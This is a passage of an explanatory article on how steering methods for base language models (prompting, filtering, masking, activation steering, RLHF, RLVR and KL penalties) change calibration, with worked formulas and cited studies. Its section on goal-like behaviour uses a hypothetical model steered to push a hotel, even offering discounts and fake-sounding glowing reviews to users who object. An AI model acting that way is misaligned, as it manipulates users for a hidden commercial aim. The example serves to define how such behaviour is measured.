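# Steering Base Language Models: Effects on Calibration and Goal-Like Behaviour

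## What base models, steering and calibration are

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It outputs probabilities, and on many kinds of question these are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Most people who use a base model steer it towards the content they want by writing a prompt, discarding unwanted samples, altering the network's internal state while it runs, or training it further. Researchers who study steering want to know which methods preserve the model's calibration and which make a text predictor behave as if it had goals.

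### Next-token prediction

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

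P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A program generates text by sampling, which means it picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to 0.84 and 0.16, and 2 flattens them to 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Probabilities that are calibrated at temperature 1 are therefore overconfident at 0.5, even though the model itself is unchanged.

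Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain phrase continues with "Paris" seven times in ten and with "Lyon" the other three. A model that gives "Paris" 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 (in natural logarithms). At 0.9 the loss is 0.765, because the three misses cost so much, and at 0.5 it is 0.693. Nothing beats 0.7. In general, if p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's, then

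expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is the part that no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) lists it among the strictly proper rules. Many sensible-looking scores are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred. This score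 favours exaggeration, because someone who believes "Paris" has a 0.7 chance expects to score 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

Scoring one token at a time is enough to reward the right probability for a whole sequence, because that probability is the product of the tokens' conditional probabilities, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. But a proper scoring rule only determines where the loss is lowest. It doesn't explain why real networks get close enough to that minimum for their answers to be calibrated.

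### Ways of steering a model

Steering, in the broad sense, is any method of directing a model's outputs towards chosen content, whether or not it changes the weights. Some researchers, including Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) in *From Weights to Activations*, use the word only for interventions on a network's internal activations. "Activation steering" is a less ambiguous name for these interventions.

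The easiest way to steer a base model is with a prompt, the text that comes before the model's continuation. The model continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document, so a person who wants a recipe might write a title and the first two ingredients. A few-shot prompt consists of several solved examples, and the model continues the pattern. Neither method changes the model's weights, and Ostermann and colleagues note that both are sensitive to phrasing and to the order of the examples.

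In filtering, a program draws several outputs from the model and keeps only those that pass some test. This is conditioning in the standard probabilistic sense, because it restricts the model's distribution to outputs that pass and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Best-of-N sampling is a common related method in which the program draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

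Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network runs. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference, called a steering vector, at chosen layers while the model generates. Removing the vector restores the original model. The method depends on concepts corresponding, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations.

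The remaining methods change the weights, and together they make up post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training, but on a chosen set of example responses. It keeps the same cross-entropy loss, which is a proper scoring rule.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements of which of two responses is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to favour responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for moving its distribution away from that of a reference model. With this penalty, we can interpret the reward as evidence in Bayes' rule.

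Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a checker, such as a program that compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a training loop that samples several answers to each question, updates the weights to favour the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions. He also reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty in these runs so that the model can move further from where it started.

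Lambert gives an example of how much post-training changes. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both models were correct, but the base model's output reads like a scrap of a web page, the kind of text it was trained to predict.

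### Measuring calibration

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together: of all those a model gives at confidence p, the share that turn out right should be p. Measuring this takes a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

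ECE = Σ (group size / N) · |accuracy − confidence|

The Brier score skips the groups. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6, and gets 45 of the first group and 24 of the second right. Accuracy is 0.75 in the first group, a gap of 0.15 from its confidence, and 0.60 in the second, which leaves no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The Brier score is the average squared error. In the first group, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the 45 right answers and 0.81 for each of the 15 wrong ones. In the second, it is 0.16 for each of the 24 right answers and 0.36 for each of the 16 wrong ones. The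 total is 22.2, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.222.

The model got 69 of the 100 right, so a forecaster that states 0.69 every time has an ECE of zero. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. In weather forecasting, this is called the climatological forecast, which is the long-run average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also criticizes ECE because stating the overall accuracy every time is enough to push it towards zero.

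| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.09 | 0.2220 |
| 0.69 on all 100 | 0 | 0.2139 |
| 0.75 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.2085 |

The last row, which keeps the original model's sorting of the answers but corrects its overconfidence, has the best Brier score. The original model has the worst. It separates stronger answers from weaker ones, which the lazy forecaster does not, but its overconfidence raises its Brier score more than the sorting lowers it. ECE alone does not distinguish the second row from the third.

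Comparing ECE figures from different papers also requires care because the value depends on how researchers draw the bins and which probabilities they count. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins and counts the probability of every option in a multiple-choice question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version of ECE and counts only the probability of the model's top answer.

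### Four meanings of calibration

The confidence itself can come from several places, and researchers use one word for agreement in all of them.

Next-token calibration concerns the probabilities the network computes. These are easy to read on a multiple-choice question, because the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D are the model's confidence in each option. Confidence is harder to read from free answers, because the model splits its probability among strings with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

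To measure semantic calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. In a semantically calibrated model, top answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

Most users see a model's confidence stated in words, such as "I am 80% sure", which can differ widely from the probabilities inside the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When they asked whether a proposed answer was correct and measured the probability of the token "true", the expected calibration error was 0.027. It was 0.173 when they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and 0.275 when they used a seven-step scale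 from "very low" to "very high".

The gap also varies with the material. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that in African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal. Earlier comparisons differ on which signal is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of this to the measurement method, which can change which signal does better even when the answers are identical.

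Researchers disagree about what a model's stated percentage confidence reflects. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a rival type of model, probably goes too far in claiming that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a Gemma model whose stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. The stated confidence therefore carries some information about correctness and is more than a readout of the token probabilities.

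Distributional calibration applies where no single answer is right. If a model is asked to flip a fair coin, neither "heads" nor "tails" is an error, but a model that produces heads 95 times in 100 has failed at the task. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in this sense and distinguishes it from confidence in an answer. ECE requires answers that can be marked right or wrong, so researchers instead measure the distance between the sampled distribution and the target. The target can also be a population's opinions. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the prompt gives a probability for each possible answer to an opinion question, and researchers test whether 250 draws reproduce those probabilities.

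A model can be well calibrated in one sense but not in another. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) is its main finding. In one of its tests, every instruction-tuned model favoured a particular number when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. Next-token training doesn't aim for uniform choices either, because people who write down a "random" number have favourites, and a model that predicted their text accurately would reproduce them.

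### Predicting text and being right about the world

A base model predicts documents, which can be wrong. Suppose eight in ten web pages on the subject claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that gives the claim a probability of 0.8 matches how often the pages make it, but assigns a high probability to something false.

Calibration is always relative to some distribution, as Nakkiran and colleagues make explicit in their definition. On a trivia benchmark, the distribution consists of questions paired with an answer key, and a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it agrees with the key. This calibration carries over to the world to the extent that the key is correct and the prompt resembles a document whose author gets such questions right. Given a prompt in the style of a conspiracy forum, a model could predict very accurately what the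 forum's members would write, including their false claims.

### Goal-like behaviour

Behaviour is goal-like if it tends to produce the same outcome across varied circumstances and adjusts when obstacles appear. This definition is useful because an experimenter can apply it without deciding whether a network wants anything. Suppose a company steers a model to promote its hotel. If the model names the hotel in most replies about travel but drops the subject when a user objects, it only has a bias. If it also brings up the hotel in replies about tax and gardening, and responds to an objection by offering a discount and then a glowing review, its behaviour is goal-like. The experimenter can test the first condition by varying the start of the conversation and counting how often the outcome recurs, and the second by blocking the model's route to that outcome and counting how often it finds another.

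Base models complicate the test because they can write characters who have goals. A base model that continues the record of a chess game may well produce moves that press for checkmate and answer the opponent's defence, but it no longer pursues checkmate if the text becomes a newspaper column. The varied circumstances therefore have to include different documents and characters, or the test will detect the goals of whoever the text is about.

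Calibration and goals can also vary independently. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes a calibrated model overconfident without giving it an outcome to pursue, while the hotel promoter might still state accurate odds on trivia questions. Worse calibration therefore doesn't prove that a model has a goal, and calibration and goals need separate experiments.

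## How each steering method changes the model's probabilities

A base model gives a probability to every possible text, and steering changes those probabilities. Some methods keep the ratios between the probabilities of all acceptable texts, so the steered model may keep the base model's calibration. Others change those ratios, often by amounts one can calculate exactly. In the formulas below, π₀(x) is the base model's probability for a whole text x, and π(x) is the probability after steering.

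### Conditioning and prompts

Let c(x) be a condition that every text either meets or fails, such as "x is a sonnet". In symbols, conditioning on it gives

π₀(x | c(x)) = π₀(x) / Z if x meets the condition, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability that the base model gives to texts that meet the condition. Conditioning divides the probability of each of these texts by Z, so a sonnet that was three times as likely as another is still three times as likely afterwards.

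If π₀ matched the true frequencies of documents, the conditioned distribution would match the true frequencies among documents that meet the condition. Exact conditioning therefore adds no miscalibration, but it can magnify existing errors. When only one text in a million meets the condition, a base model can be badly wrong about those texts with almost no effect on its average training loss, but after conditioning, those texts make up the whole distribution.

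Prompting is a special case of conditioning where the condition fixes certain tokens. The network already computes the probability of each token given the text before it, so conditioning on an opening takes no extra computation. Conditioning on the last words of a story is just as well defined, but a model that generates text from left to right has no direct way to do it.

Many useful conditions don't specify particular tokens. For example, "the story never mentions violence" is true of many stories that have no particular word in common. A user can write "The following story contains no violence" at the top, but this conditions on the presence of that sentence, and some stories that include it contain violence anyway. Many stories with such a sentence are also written for small children, so the prompt would change the vocabulary and plot too.

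How much this matters in practice is debatable. Better wording narrows the gap, and so do soft prompts, where developers optimise the prompt's numerical vectors instead of choosing words (although that is already a form of training). Other conditions are out of reach because the texts that meet them are too unlikely to find by drawing samples. For example, the base model gives some probability to texts that open with the prime factors of a given 600-digit number, but far too little for one to turn up in practice.

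### Filtering and masking

Filtering, or rejection sampling, can impose conditions that no prompt can express. A program draws a given acceptable text x with probability π₀(x), and a draw passes the test with probability Z. An accepted text is therefore x with probability π₀(x)/Z, which is exactly the conditioning formula.

The drawback is the amount of computation, since the program needs on average 1/Z draws for each text it keeps (*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, 2025). *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) puts the acceptance rate below 1% in many tasks that require structured output.

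Masking enforces a rule with less computation. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero and rescales the others. Developers often use it to make output follow a formal grammar. Every text follows the rule, so none is discarded, but the resulting distribution differs from the model's original distribution conditioned on the rule, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) also notes.

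For example, suppose a model begins a story with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Stories that begin with A end well with probability 0.9, and those that begin with B end well with probability 0.1. The user wants only good endings.

| | A, good ending | A, bad ending | B, good ending | B, bad ending | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Conditioned on a good ending | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.9 |
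| Bad endings masked | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |

Conditioning raises A to 0.9, because nine in ten of the stories that end well began with A. Masking leaves A at 0.5. Neither opening breaks the rule, so the program blocks nothing at the first step, and at the second it forces a good ending onto whatever came before. Half of its stories are then of a kind that the base model thought would probably end badly. To condition exactly, the program would have to weight each token by the chance that the text will go on to meet the condition:

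P(next token | text so far, c) ∝ P₀(next token | text so far) · P₀(c | text so far, next token)

For the openings, this compares 0.5 × 0.9 with 0.5 × 0.1. Masking replaces the second factor with 1 whenever success is still possible. The true factor is a sum over all possible continuations, which usually has far too many terms to compute.

Best-of-N sampling draws N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. This isn't conditioning, because whether a text is kept depends on the other texts drawn. Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and N is four. If the first answer scores higher, it is kept unless all four draws are the second, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 0.992. If the second answer scores higher, its probability rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76.

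Activation steering has no general formula of this kind, because the layers above the intervention transform the added vector in ways that depend on the text. The effect is simple, however, if a researcher adds the vector after the last layer, where only a linear map turns activations into logits. Each token's logit shifts by a fixed amount, and softmax multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that shift before rescaling. If the shift is 2 for "joyful" and 0 for "wooden", the probability of "joyful" relative to "wooden" increases by a factor of 7.4 in every context, including the description of a table. Like masking, this adjusts each token without accounting for how the text is likely to continue.

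### Reward and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward r(x) for each text. Without any penalty, training maximises the expected reward:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x)

Expected reward is an average weighted by each text's probability, so it is highest only when all the probability is on the texts with the highest reward. If one text scores best, the optimal model writes that text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, and even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would still write a single text. They add that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that collapse removes this ability.

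The usual remedy is the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the base model. Korbak and colleagues derive the distribution that maximises this objective, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a very short proof. Written out, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) [ r(x) − β log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution

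π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(x) in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the one optimum. (The Z here is a different total from the one in the conditioning formula, but it also makes the probabilities sum to one.)

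Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of π₀, and physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The formula is much older than language models, and according to Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune them largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula in reverse. It treats β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) as the model's implied reward and trains the model so that these rewards fit people's choices between responses.

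If the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the better-rewarded answer by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | First answer, if it has the higher reward | Second answer, if it has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.864 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.945 | 0.760 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99998 | 0.9999 |

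At β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the first answer rise from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 17.2, a probability of 0.945. At β = 0.1, the base model's probabilities hardly matter, and the answer with the higher reward gets nearly all the probability.

A reward can produce overconfidence without adding information. Suppose the reward is the base model's own log-probability, r(x) = log π₀(x). The optimum is then proportional to π₀(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. When β = 1, this squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5. With two possible outcomes, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.84.

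### When a reward counts as evidence

Whether the move from 0.7 to 0.945 is a mistake depends on what the reward measures. Bayes' rule for updating the base model on some evidence E is

P(x | E) = π₀(x) · P(E | x) / P(E)

This is the same formula as the tilt if r(x)/β is the log-probability of the evidence E given the text x, up to an additive constant. Korbak and colleagues give an example in which r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive and β is 1. The optimum is then exactly the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Filtering the base model's samples would produce the same distribution if each sample x were kept with probability exp(r(x)). If the reward is 0 for texts that pass a test and minus infinity for those that fail, the tilt becomes ordinary conditioning on passing the test. A chatbot trained perfectly in this way never to curse would keep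 the base model's relative probabilities for all texts without curses.

Almost any reward can formally be treated as a log-likelihood. Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so if rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it puts every exp(r/β) between 0 and 1, like a probability. The Bayesian reading is informative only if exp(r/β) is the probability of an event that somebody cares about.

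If β is too small, training gives the reward more weight than the evidence justifies. Suppose r(x) is the log-probability that one judge finds the text inoffensive. With β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is the tenth power of that probability, which is the chance that ten independent judges would all pass the text. Unless there really were ten judges, training therefore counts the same evidence ten times. A text that passes with probability 0.99 gains a factor of 2.6 over one that passes with probability 0.90, although one judge's evidence justifies a factor of only 1.1.

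In RLHF the evidence is usually about preferences. Developers commonly fit the reward model so that the difference between two texts' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first text. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the base model's odds by those preference odds. If three in four raters prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, the confident answer's odds triple. That would be a sound update on what raters like, but it is evidence about which answer is true only to the extent that raters can tell. Raters also don't always agree on what they like, and Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two RLHF projects.

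β is not even constant in some training runs. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it. If the model had moved too far, β rose, and if it had moved too little, β fell, by at most 2% per update. This is a sensible engineering device, but it is hard to square with the Bayesian reading, because evidence doesn't become stronger when a model has yet to use up its KL budget.

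With a suitable reward, fine-tuning can reproduce the effect of any prompt. If the reward gives a large bonus for each required token in its position, the tuned model concentrates its probability on texts that contain all of them. Fine-tuning can also approximate conditions that no prompt can state, such as the absence of violence. But it can't give any probability to a text that has zero probability under π₀, and it is hard to train for conditions that the base model's samples almost never meet, because training needs examples of them first.

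A reward also doesn't determine which condition the model learns. If raters reward cheerful text, the model might learn to write as if the events it describes were pleasant, or as if its narrator were under pressure to sound cheerful whatever happens, since both fit the ratings. In new situations, the first condition makes characters more likely to help one another, while the second makes them more likely to hide what they think. The formula for π* doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it assumes a reward for every text, and training computes rewards only for a sample.

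Korbak and colleagues think the Bayesian view is useful mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, so filtering and fine-tuning can be two ways to approximate the same target. They also argue that RLHF works because of the KL term rather than reward maximisation. Maximising reward without the KL term ruins the distribution, whereas non-RL methods that minimise a divergence from a target work well. It is a good argument, and it supplies the mathematics behind the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the conjecture that a model is still a predictor after RLHF. They concede that the Bayesian view can't yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments and gives little guidance on settings such as β.

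### Targets that are nearly a single answer

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that if π₀ gives every output some probability, so does π*, because exp(r/β) is never zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from the same formula that the penalty does not prevent collapse. The two results are compatible because a probability can be above zero and still far too small for anyone to see the output.

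GX-Chen and colleagues look at the ratio between two outputs, from which Z cancels:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores can easily differ by 0.1 for trivial reasons. The optimum therefore puts almost all the probability on a single answer, and longer training or more compute only brings the model closer to it.

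When the less likely output has the higher reward, β determines which output is more likely after training. In one of their simulations, two good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. They should be equally likely after training when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained distribution switched from the first output to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

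If two outputs have the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the base model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.006, the first remains a hundred times as likely as the second.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the base model's ratio between their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good output to have a high probability. For calibration, however, it is the right behaviour. A model conditioned on being correct should keep its ratios among the correct answers, and equal rewards, read as Bayesian evidence, favour neither answer. The two ways they describe for the target to concentrate on one answer therefore have different implications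 for calibration. When reward differences and β are both small, the target exaggerates the evidence, whereas when rewards are equal, it only inherits a preference the base model already had.

Some researchers have hoped to avoid collapse by penalising the forward divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of the reverse one, KL(π ‖ π₀). The reasoning is that fitting a distribution by forward KL tends to spread probability over everything the target covers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the version published at the conference ICLR, argues that common settings lead to concentrated targets with either penalty. With forward KL the optimum is

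π(x) = β π₀(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again keep the base model's ratios. For the two answers at 0.7 and 0.3, with a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, this formula gives the first answer 0.892 at β = 0.5 and 0.972 at β = 0.1. The reverse penalty gives 0.945 and 0.99998. So the forward penalty is gentler, since the losing answer shrinks roughly in proportion to β and not exponentially, but a small β still leaves little for it.

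Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that π* is flat across all good outputs. It sets a threshold for a good reward and picks as an anchor the good output z that the base model finds most likely. Every good output y then gets the reward

r(z) + β ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

Substituting this into the tilt makes π₀(y) exp(r/β) the same for every good y. For two solutions with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.006, and β = 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, which makes them equally likely after the tilt.

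GX-Chen and colleagues tried this on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the correct format and 0 for anything else. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across several values of β ended up writing only one of the two numbers. Many runs with MARA wrote both numbers about equally often and in the correct format.

Most of the collapsed runs settled on "1", which was more likely under the base model. The formula for π* doesn't predict this collapse, because both numbers earn the same reward and the optimum would therefore keep the base model's ratio between them. Something in the training must have moved the runs past that optimum.

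### Rewards of zero and one

Dymetman offers one explanation, which applies when the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. Without a KL penalty, every distribution over valid outputs earns the maximum reward of 1. RLVR runs that drop the penalty therefore don't favour a model that keeps the full variety of the base model over one that always gives the same correct answer.

With the penalty, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on validity as β approaches zero. In his example, the base model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. In the limit, those three have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the other two have zero. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any that produces only valid outputs. A small β therefore moves the optimum towards true conditioning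 when the reward is a pass-or-fail check, but towards the top-scoring text when the reward is a graded score.

The formula also shows how little a value of β means by itself. If the base model's outputs are valid with probability A, the tilted model's outputs are valid with probability

A exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A exp(1/β) )

For 90% of outputs to be valid after steering, β must be 0.23 if 10% of the base model's outputs are valid, and 0.45 if 50% are. The same β can therefore steer different base models by very different amounts.

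A real network may not be able to represent the conditioned distribution. It would have to adjust its probabilities at every token according to how likely the text is to end up valid, the factor that masking leaves out. A single memorised answer is easy to represent. If the network can't represent the exact target, training can only produce an imperfect distribution, and at small β the share of valid outputs outweighs everything else in the score. Dymetman compares a distribution that is 93% valid and close to the conditioned model with another that is 98% valid and far from it. For small enough β, the second one scores higher.

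He then computed a case exactly. Three possible tokens make 27 sequences of length three, and a sequence is valid if its last token equals its first. The base model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model could only use the previous token to predict the next, so it had no access to the first token when predicting the third. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence, 000.

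The same restricted model could have come much closer to the conditioned distribution. The collapsed model's total variation distance from it was about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for the best restricted model he found.

This is a toy example, and Dymetman calls the mechanism a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. When he removed the restriction so that the model could represent the conditioned distribution perfectly, gradient descent at small β often still collapsed. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem, so collapse depends on the path training takes as well as on the network's limits.

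One alternative is to minimise the forward divergence from the conditioned distribution to the model. In practice this means sampling from the base model, keeping the valid samples and running ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. The loss is then a proper scoring rule whose target is the conditioned base model, whereas supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source targets the distribution of those answers. If the network is too limited to match the target, spreading probability over every valid output can also put probability on invalid ones. In the three-token example, the model with the lowest forward divergence produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model.

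### How expected reward amplifies popular answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the training process itself. They study a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes with softmax probabilities and follows the gradient of expected reward. Let aᵢ be the advantage of outcome i, which is its reward minus the current average. Then for any two outcomes

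d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

Each outcome's update is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, because an outcome only affects training when the model samples it. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the first answer's update is 0.10 and the second's is 0.06, so the gap between their probabilities grows even though their rewards are equal.

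Their claim that collapse is inevitable is stronger than this equation supports. In the example, the advantages shrink as the wrong answer becomes less likely, so the drift slows. Sinha and colleagues also state that the result holds regardless of any KL penalty, but they prove it only for expected reward without one. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model, and the optimum is again π*. The equation does show that the path towards the optimum favours answers that are already common, and a training run that stops early or uses a weak penalty can end up far from π*.

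In one experiment, 35 paths through a grid led to one outcome and 7 paths led to another, with the same reward for both. Standard training produced both outcomes early on, but later produced almost only the one with 35 paths. Language is similar in that some meanings can be phrased in many more ways than others.

The proposed correction divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome, estimated from how often that outcome appears in a batch of samples. This cancels the multiplier, and training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The correction was tested with Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark where several hypotheses fit the same observations and the model should find them all. Compared with standard training, it raised the share of valid causal graphs recovered from 16% to 44%, three-dimensional structures from 32% to 90%,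 and logical expressions from 10% to 61%. Both methods used a KL penalty.

This is a large gain in variety, but neither this method nor MARA restores the base model's probabilities. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to two diagnoses because both are clearly written, and the base model gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.006. Either method would make them about equally likely, which is fine for brainstorming but bad for forecasting because it discards the hundredfold difference between them.

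The Bayesian interpretation still describes the optimum when the reward is the log-likelihood of a real event and β doesn't cause that likelihood to be counted several times. It also holds in the limit for pass-or-fail rewards. In both cases, gradient training of a finite network isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum. An RLHF or RLVR model whose probabilities are too sharp may therefore have matched a sharp target accurately or missed a calibrated one, and we can't tell which from the final probabilities alone.

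### Putting labels in the training text

Another approach represents a property of a whole text as a token, so that a prompt can specify it. Developers label the training text by how well it scores, train the model to predict text together with its labels, and then prompt it with the label they want.

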